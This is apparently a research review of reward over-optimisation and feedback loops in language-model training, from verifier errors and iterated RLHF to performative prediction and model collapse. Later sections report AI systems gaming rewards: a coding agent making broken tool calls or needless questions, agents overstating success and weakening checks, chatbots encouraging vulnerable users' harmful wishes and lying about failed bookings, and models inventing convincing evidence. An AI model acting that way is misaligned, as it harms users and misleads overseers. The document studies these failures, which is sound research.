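Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, which roughly measures how much comparisons on one prompt inform another. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), extra distance can't raise the ceiling. With p = 1, that point is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. The larger dataset has 500 times as many comparisons but raises the ceiling by only 37%.

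Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew with √(ln M), which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95% when noise had reversed a third of them. A curve in ln M fitted nearly as well. They only selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not retrain a chatbot. Their theory also assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, with random error at most, so it leaves out shared biases such as the preference for agreement.

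The clearest recent evidence that quality can fall while a proxy rises comes from training on checklists. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical rubrics and tested on a separate health benchmark. Its score on that benchmark, the gold score, peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

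### When a program checks the answer

Many developers now train models on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This removes human taste from the reward, but the program, called a verifier, can accept a wrong answer.

Random mistakes do limited harm. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by the rate ρ₀ at which it accepts wrong answers and the rate ρ₁ at which it rejects correct ones. The average reward is then

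ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · (share of correct answers).

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the average reward is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the share of correct answers. At these rates, a higher reward still means more correct answers, although the training signal is weaker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites experiments in which training still worked despite double-digit error rates.

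A verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong answer is more dangerous, but researchers disagree about how much more. The optimal model under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio of correct answers to accepted wrong ones, because it multiplies both shares by the same factor. If the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and gives an accepted wrong answer 1% of the time, accepted wrong answers never exceed about 3%. However, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that real training adjusts weights shared by all prompts, often with little or no KL penalty. A trick that works on one prompt can then carry over to others, as can the habit of answering correctly. The paper cites some studies in which training made rare cheating more common, and others in which systematic errors slowed learning or made it collapse.

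*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. It also proves that what a developer observes during training is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. As a remedy, it proposes auditing some answers for correctness and feeding the results back into training.

Stronger models seem to exploit such rewards less, but they still do it. *SpecBench* (2026) scored coding agents on tests they could see and on hidden ones. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

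### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

A sceptic could object that the gold-model experiments don't measure anyone's interests. The gold model is itself a network that makes errors, so a falling gold score might only mean that its scores have diverged from the proxy model's.

In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold model stands in for whoever supplies the labels. The proxy learns from those labels imperfectly, and optimisation exploits its errors, so the result gets worse by the labeller's own standard. This can happen whether or not the labeller has good judgment. A product trained on its users' reactions has this problem and a second one, because what users reward differs from what serves them. The paper states that its method leaves out this second problem.

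The objection does give reason to doubt the exact position of the peak. If the gold model and the proxy come from the same family, they may share blind spots, in which case the gold score will keep rising after quality has begun to fall. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this. Their gold model learned from Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of held-out pairs, but those pairs were stories written by people. In one run, when the gold model rated the trained writer highest, 94% of the writer's stories began with the same line. A different judge compared the quick judges' best writers with the reasoning judges' best writers and chose the quick judges' in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

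Quality rose and then fell whether it was measured with gold reward models, GPT-4's preferences or checklists, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one particular substitute for human judgment. But a curve fitted to a different gold model is not a reliable guide to how much KL divergence is safe for a chatbot.

### When to stop

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for doing this without seeing the true reward. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain.

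In the warmth and substance example, the true angle is 37 degrees and the steepest gain is √5, or 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit until the reply is full and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training when the reply is full and quality is at its peak of 1.4. A developer who trusted the proxy more and set θ at 15 degrees would have a threshold of 0.58, so training would continue to the end and quality would fall to 1.0.

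Stopping early can also sacrifice quality. If the proxy had been perfect, stopping when the reply was full would have given up a fifth of the available quality. Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, across 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it sacrificed between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an estimate of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which is noisy and difficult to obtain in large environments.

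Other stopping methods also need some measurement of quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a procedure for finding the best n in best-of-n, which has to be calibrated once on responses whose true reward is known. The formulas for the peak require α and β, which a developer can only estimate from gold scores or human judgments at several distances. These values change with each new reward model. Training a new reward model on fresh labels can also postpone the decline. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased with each round, though the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

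## What repeating the loop adds

A feedback loop repeats the round of training described so far, each time with new reactions and usually from a new starting point. Repetition can correct a reward model's mistakes, because each release produces the responses that the reward model overrated, and people can then rate them lower. It can also compound mistakes, because each version carries over tendencies from the one before. Whether mistakes are corrected or compounded depends largely on whether they change from round to round.

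### Starting each version from the last

The KL penalty holds a model near its reference model, and in a loop the developer has to choose that reference anew for every version. Suppose the developer always uses the previous version, trains each time to the optimum, and keeps the same reward r. Each round then multiplies the probability of a response by e^(r/β), apart from normalisation. If π_0 is the first version, the version after k rounds is

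π_k(y|x), proportional to π_0(y|x) · e^(k · r(x, y)/β).

A single round with the penalty coefficient cut from β to β/k would produce the same model as k rounds at β. Ten cautious rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same model as one aggressive round at β = 0.1.

In the earlier example of raters who mildly prefer agreement, four rounds at β = 1 raise agreement with a false statement from 20% to 65%, and ten rounds raise it to 97%. Each round moves the model at most about 0.03 nats from the previous version, but after ten rounds it is 1.45 nats from the original.

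A model's distance from its starting point can grow much faster than the number of rounds. Suppose the warmth of its responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward rises in proportion to warmth. Each round then shifts the average by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. If the averages of two such distributions differ by m, their KL divergence is m²/2, so a round that produces a divergence of 1 nat shifts the average by √2, or about 1.41. Ten rounds shift it by 14.1, which puts the tenth version 100 nats from the starting model. A developer who compared each version only with the one before it would measure 1 nat every time. Small losses that a gate permits at each release can add up unnoticed in a similar way.

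If the developer keeps the first version as the reference throughout, a second round with the same reward returns the same model, so neither drift nor improvement accumulates. The moving-average reference that Meta uses for its character chats trails behind the model, so it probably slows drift without stopping it. However, Nie and colleagues describe a training process that starts from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, which limits how much drift the weights carry from one version to the next. Drift can still pass through the training data, because much of it consists of responses that models from the same series wrote and a reward model selected.

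Real loops also change the reward as new feedback arrives. The exponents then add up:

π_k(y|x) is proportional to π_0(y|x) · e^((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k)/β).

Each reward combines quality, a bias that stays the same, and an error that is new and independent each round. Over nine rounds the independent errors partly cancel, as they do when a developer averages many users' reactions. The bias stays just as large relative to quality, but the model is under nine times the pressure. In the example of warmth and substance, a fixed bias did no harm until the reply had no room left, and then the reply lost its substance.

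The formula assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that a response keeps its score however common it becomes. But users may tire of a compliment they read repeatedly. If they do, the reward for flattery falls, and new feedback trains the model to flatter less.

### What fresh labels correct

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested how far new labels help. In each round, their chatbot, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of people, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices, then trained the chatbot against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran each variant for four rounds with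 eight random seeds, or four seeds in one case.

Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the chatbot was about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, chatbots that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at such distances. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. Some over-optimisation remained in every variant, and far from the starting model the proxy's scores still diverged from the gold model's, though less abruptly than in the first round.

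Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling gives the fourth reward model about four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of its advantage comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, probably because their labels covered the kinds of response produced by training against the previous proxy, including those it scored too highly.

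Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their weights gave no clear advantage over using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling the data.

Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust option. When each round continued from the last version, the divergence accumulated, as expected from the derivation above. Those chatbots over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left later training with fewer alternatives to choose between. Blending the weights of the last version with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but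 it could not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly. Restarting from the original model also has a drawback, because each round has to relearn the gains of the previous one.

The experiment used small models and a fixed labeller. As in other gold-model experiments, the labels also had no bias for the reward models to learn. If annotators or users prefer answers that agree with them, a fourth reward model with four times the data will learn that preference more accurately than the first did. The experiment supports the idea that repeating the loop corrects a reward model's errors in learning from its labels, but it did not test what happens when the labels are biased.

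In production, an old reward model can become nearly useless within weeks, which is another reason to keep collecting labels. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on annotators' comparisons collected up to each of four dates in 2024 and tested every model on every batch of comparisons. The table gives their accuracy on comparisons that annotators made while chatting live with Meta's characters, where guessing would score 50%.

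| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

A reward model did little better than chance on batches collected after its training data. Retraining it on a batch raised its accuracy to between 63% and 67%. The drop was milder when annotators judged prerecorded conversations. In that setting, accuracy was 56–62% on later batches and 72–74% after retraining on them.

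Nie and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to how complex and changeable live conversation is. Some of the recovery may be less useful than it looks, because a reward model could raise its accuracy on a batch by learning something peculiar to that batch, such as the style of whichever model wrote the better responses that month. Accuracy on the oldest batch did not fall as newer data came in, so the new labels at least did not conflict with the old ones. The team credits this to keeping its annotation guidelines almost unchanged. Users follow no guidelines, so there is less reason to expect their thumbs-up ratings to stay consistent over a year.

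Training on fresh prompts also helped. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model with newer prompts did 10.6% better on depth of engagement and 1.6% better on breadth. Both measures are proxies, so the test shows that fresh data make optimisation for the reward more effective, whether or not the reward tracks quality.

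### Repeated selection as a hidden reward

The same compounding can occur when nobody trains a reward model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, introduced earlier for its planning results, proves that fine-tuning on selected outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE moves the weights in the direction

average of R(x, y) · ∇ ln π(y|x),

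where ∇ ln π(y|x) is the change in weights that most quickly makes response y more likely. If R is 1 for the responses that people keep and 0 for the rest, the discarded responses drop out. The remainder is the ordinary fine-tuning update on the kept responses, multiplied by the share that people kept. The two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction. When the training set also includes outputs from earlier versions, *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* shows that the equivalence still holds if REINFORCE gives those outputs extra weights to account for how likely the current model is to write them.

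The planning experiment used Qwen3 4B, an open model, on 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each new generation trained on the shortest valid solution found so far for each task. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% for both blocks and Sokoban, and by 401% for rovers. The model was trained and tested on the same tasks, so some of the gain may come from remembering solutions. Memory can't explain all of it, because later generations solved block problems that needed longer plans. The original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

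Most of the improvement came from keeping only valid solutions for training. On the block tasks, the original model solved 52 on average. The fifth generation solved 154 with this selection and 79 without it, even though the unselected training set had 4,017 examples and the selected one had 356.

A validator either accepts or rejects a given response, while users keep some kinds of response more often than others. Suppose users keep a response y with probability a(y), and the next version learns to match the distribution of kept responses exactly. After k generations, the probability of y is proportional to π_0(y) · a(y)^k, which is the earlier formula with ln a(y) in place of r/β. If users keep 60% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones, and the first version writes equal numbers of each, the confident share reaches 86% after ten generations, whether or not confident answers are more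 often right.

With a perfect validator, a(y) is either 1 or 0, and raising it to a higher power changes nothing. In this idealised case, one round of selection on a given task would be enough, so later gains in planning have to come from skills that carry over to tasks the model couldn't solve before. But when users have only a slight preference, each further round amplifies its effect. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* warns that biases in the selection process may accumulate over generations, and that the hidden reward may conflict with safety training.

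### How a release changes its own data

So far, this report has assumed that feedback comes from a fixed population with fixed tastes. In a product, the deployed version of the model influences who uses it, what they ask and perhaps what they like.

In a hypothetical product with 1,000 users, half want short factual answers and half want company. The first group gives a thumbs-up to 60% of the responses it rates and the second to 80%, for an average of 70% if they rate equally often. Each cycle releases a warmer model, after which 30% of the remaining users in the first group and 10% in the second leave. After five cycles, 379 users remain and 78% of them want company. The average thumbs-up rate has risen to 76%, although nobody has changed their mind and most users have left. A reward model trained on the remaining users' ratings would favour warmth even more.

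A similar effect can distort measures of engagement. Nie and colleagues measure depth of engagement only among users who engaged at all during the test week, so this measure can rise when light users drop out. Their measure of breadth counts everyone assigned to the test, which guards against this distortion while the test runs.

The deployed version also writes half of every conversation that later becomes a training prompt. To study the effect of this, Nie and colleagues trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning after removing all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps. They attribute the rise to language models imitating earlier turns in a conversation, which training can amplify. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the reward model may still have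 given higher scores to an excitable tone that tends to come with emojis. If the explanation is right, one version's habits can pass to the next through the prompts, even when the reward doesn't favour them. The team now removes such patterns from its training prompts.

That experiment measured a change in the model, but users may change as well. They may stop bringing tasks that the model handles badly, which leaves the developer with little feedback on those tasks, or they may come to expect the style they are used to. Systems that recommend films or products raise the same concern. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) includes recommendations among the predictions that can change what they predict, because recommendations shape preferences and therefore consumption. The paper also provides a general theory of what happens when a developer keeps retraining on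 data that the previous model has influenced.

### When retraining settles down

Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the developer has released that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Repeated retraining picks the next model to suit the data that the current one produced:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ_t).

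A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes by at most s times any change in the data or the parameters.
- The loss is strongly convex: it curves upward by at least c everywhere, and so has one clear minimum.
- The data respond weakly to the model: changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, with ε < c/s. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

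Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εs/c. If εs/c is one half, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about 1,000.

Repeated retraining can settle at a stable level and still amplify what users originally wanted. In a simple example, users initially want a warmth of 0.2 on some scale, and after each release they want 0.2 plus 0.25 times that version's warmth. A developer who retrains to match their current wishes releases versions with a warmth of 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on. Warmth approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267, a third more than users wanted at the start. If the multiplier were 0.9, warmth would approach 2, ten times what they first wanted. If it were 1 or more, warmth would grow without limit.

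Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one half and 1 when it predicts less. Each retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The researchers show that convergence can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold.

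Large language models don't obviously meet these conditions. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by making the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Wolf and colleagues apply the theory to their own loop, treating the reward model as what the developer retrains. They point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot trained against it, so the third condition generally fails.

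The theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption fails when users have left or formed new habits, because returning to an old version doesn't undo those changes. The theorem is therefore less useful as a guarantee for any product than as a guide to what makes a loop unstable, which is data that change a lot when the model changes.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

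Once retraining no longer changes the model, that model is the best one for the data it produces. It may not be the one the developer wants, which is the model with the lowest loss after release, when users have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models are close if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

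Their construction is abstract, but its arithmetic can be applied to a chatbot. Let d be the depth of the model's answers, from 0 to 1, and q the depth of users' questions. The value of a conversation is d · q − d²/2. Deep answers help with deep questions, but they take time to read. Users adapt to the model by asking questions of depth q = 0.75d. For any fixed set of questions, value is highest when d = q, so each retrained model's answers are a quarter shallower than the last model's.

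| Version | Depth of answers | Expected value on existing questions | Value once users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | – | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

Every candidate beats the deployed version on the questions users currently ask, but once users adapt, each release is worse than the one before. The process satisfies all three conditions for convergence and approaches a depth of zero, where the conversations have no value. Keeping the first version would have been the best choice. Each candidate would pass an offline evaluation on logged conversations, and an A/B test would detect the loss only if it ran long enough for users to change their questions.

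The guarantee that stable and optimal models lie close together doesn't help in this case, because it limits the distance between them to 1.5 on a scale that is only 1 wide. Miller and colleagues conclude that a developer has to anticipate how users will respond, because retraining until nothing changes leads only to stability. They propose estimating how the data change in response to the model, then accounting for that change when optimising it.

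An accurate reward model also doesn't show that the loop is going well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A reward model that regains its accuracy after each retraining, as Meta's did, may be adapting to changes in users or to habits that the product has encouraged.

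### Drift is different from model collapse

Repeated training can also degrade a model even without a reward. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline of generative models when developers train successive generations on more and more AI-generated data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the concept to Shumailov and colleagues, who showed the effect with a normal distribution. Each generation estimates the distribution from the previous generation's samples, and the variance shrinks towards zero.

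Collapse happens because each generation loses information. With 100 samples per generation and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, because estimates from a finite sample tend to understate the spread. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that biased estimation speeds up the process. Collapse can happen without any preferences, but in reward-driven drift the feedback sets the direction. In the earlier warmth example, the average moved by 14 standard deviations while the spread stayed the same.

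The usual protection against collapse is to keep real data in the training set, though researchers disagree about how well it works. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data instead of replacing them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a later result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports an intermediate result, in which accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* notes that researchers use "model collapse" in several senses.

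Unlike these experiments, a feedback loop gets new information from people's reactions every round. In the planning experiment, researchers including Ilia Shumailov saw no clear sign of collapse after ten generations of selected outputs. They say it is unknown whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

Training on recycled outputs and optimising for a reward can both make a model's answers more alike, so the two problems can be hard to tell apart. The chatbots that Wolf and colleagues trained continuously from one round to the next lost variety through reward optimisation, without statistical collapse. A developer who notices this loss of variety in a product might add human-written text to the training data. That could restore variety lost to recycled outputs, but if the answers converged because users reward one style, the next round of feedback would push them back towards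 it.

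## Behaviours that raise feedback without raising quality

Users experience over-optimisation as particular habits in the model, each of which starts from a flaw in how the developer computes the reward. In Cursor's live product, for example, the coding model Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without writing better code.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. It began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor's pipeline discarded any training example with a broken call.

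Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a successful attempt scores +1, a failed one scores −1, and a broken call scores 0 because it is discarded. If the model solves a task 30% of the time, an attempt scores −0.4 on average, which is worse than a broken call. If it solves the task 80% of the time, an attempt averages 0.6, which is better. Training never rewarded broken calls directly. It made failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, other outputs, including broken calls, became more likely. No penalty offset the increase for broken calls. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, since a broken call that also scores −1 can never do better than an attempt.

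In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the changes it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

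This was probably harder to fix than the broken calls, because a clarifying question, unlike a broken call, is sometimes useful. A flat penalty on questions would push the model to make edits based on guesses. In Meta's character chats, the bias was toward too few questions, because users rarely gave a clarifying question a thumbs-up. Whether a loop produces too many or too few questions depends on how the developer scores them.

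### Whether users expose each hack

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking more likely, but they expect users to catch it, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

Neither of Cursor's own cases fits this well. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call may have been annoyed, but the pipeline discarded that example, so the annoyance had no effect on training. The team discovered Composer's excess questions by monitoring its behaviour. A user who gets one unnecessary question has little reason to complain and can't see that editing rates are falling across the product. Cursor's cases are also subject to selection bias, since it can only write about the hacks it noticed.

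The argument is strongest when failures show up quickly. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user returns, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, because the user would judge a finished result. That only helps if the user can tell whether the result is good. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group Transluce analysed real coding sessions and found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. These findings don't show that training on user feedback caused the behaviour.

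A habit can also persist when users notice it. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more often because a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality wrote 2.5% of responses but produced 66.7% of these mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

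OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the habit spread. Some rewarded responses contained the creatures, so the model wrote about them more often, and OpenAI then used the model's outputs as fine-tuning data. When OpenAI searched the data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the personality in mid-March and removed the faulty reward. That reward came from OpenAI rather than from users' ratings, but a habit that users reward could spread through reused outputs in the same way.

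### Training against simulated users

Goblins are harmless, but user feedback might also teach a chatbot something dangerous. Testing this with real people would mean repeatedly retraining the chatbot on the ratings of vulnerable users, which would be expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

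Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In each round, it talked with a second language model that played the user and rated its responses. The researchers kept the responses with especially good or bad ratings and labelled them thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on these responses with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from single labelled responses rather than pairs. The updated chatbot started the next round, and this continued until the reward stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts in four settings.

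| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Travel booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
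| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot was mostly well behaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

Every simulated user in these runs rewarded the harmful response. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes. Background notes in the prompt described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful wishes of the vulnerable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't call anyone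 gullible.

Such a small group is enough because the formula for the best attainable model under a KL penalty gives the best distribution of responses for each prompt x separately. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is writing, the best response to a vulnerable user doesn't depend on how many other users there are. A smaller group supplies fewer examples, which may slow learning but doesn't change the optimum. Without such a clue, the model would have to treat all users alike. If encouragement earned +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest, it would average −0.96, and training would remove it. Paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because the model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its response.

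Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect from average scores. Suppose a chatbot encourages harm in 90% of its conversations with the 2% of users who are vulnerable, and never otherwise. The overall rate is 1.8%, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 40% chance of seeing no cases. A benchmark whose prompts contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour would miss it, however many prompts it had. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their chatbots. The scores often didn't change even when every simulated user had rewarded harm, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original chatbot's.

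The obvious fixes had mixed results. Making ordinary safety data up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started nudging users away from the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This nudging often got past the filter that caught the lies, and it still earned better ratings than admitting the error.

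When Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a private scratchpad, which it had not had in training, it almost always justified the harmful response as being good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a response, so reading it would not have settled the matter either.

Williams and colleagues used prompts to determine what the simulated users liked, so the experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback but doesn't measure how common such feedback is. They call their setup for risky choices unrealistic. The therapy chatbot was also given a written description of each user, whereas a product's model would have to get the same information from the conversation or from stored memories. The 2% result matters only if a small minority of real users reward harmful responses and are identifiable from what they write. Both conditions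 seem plausible for a product with millions of users.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model correct more often or only more convincing, using paid human evaluators in a laboratory setting.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 problems for each task and compared the evaluators' verdicts with the known answers, before and after training the model.

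The 7-billion-parameter question-answering model was trained against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For programs, the reward was based on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

| Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
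|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

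After training, the model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing to people. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on writing tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

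### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the work, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause of the original result. They found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was not given the story. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

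Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena style of reward and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both this model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the gap in accuracy between the two setups, and the older model or its prompt may explain the slight decline in the original one.

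The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The programming result may hold up better. The training code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could favour dense, unreadable code. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, doubts that these limits account for most of the effect. In a reply printed there, the original team says that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

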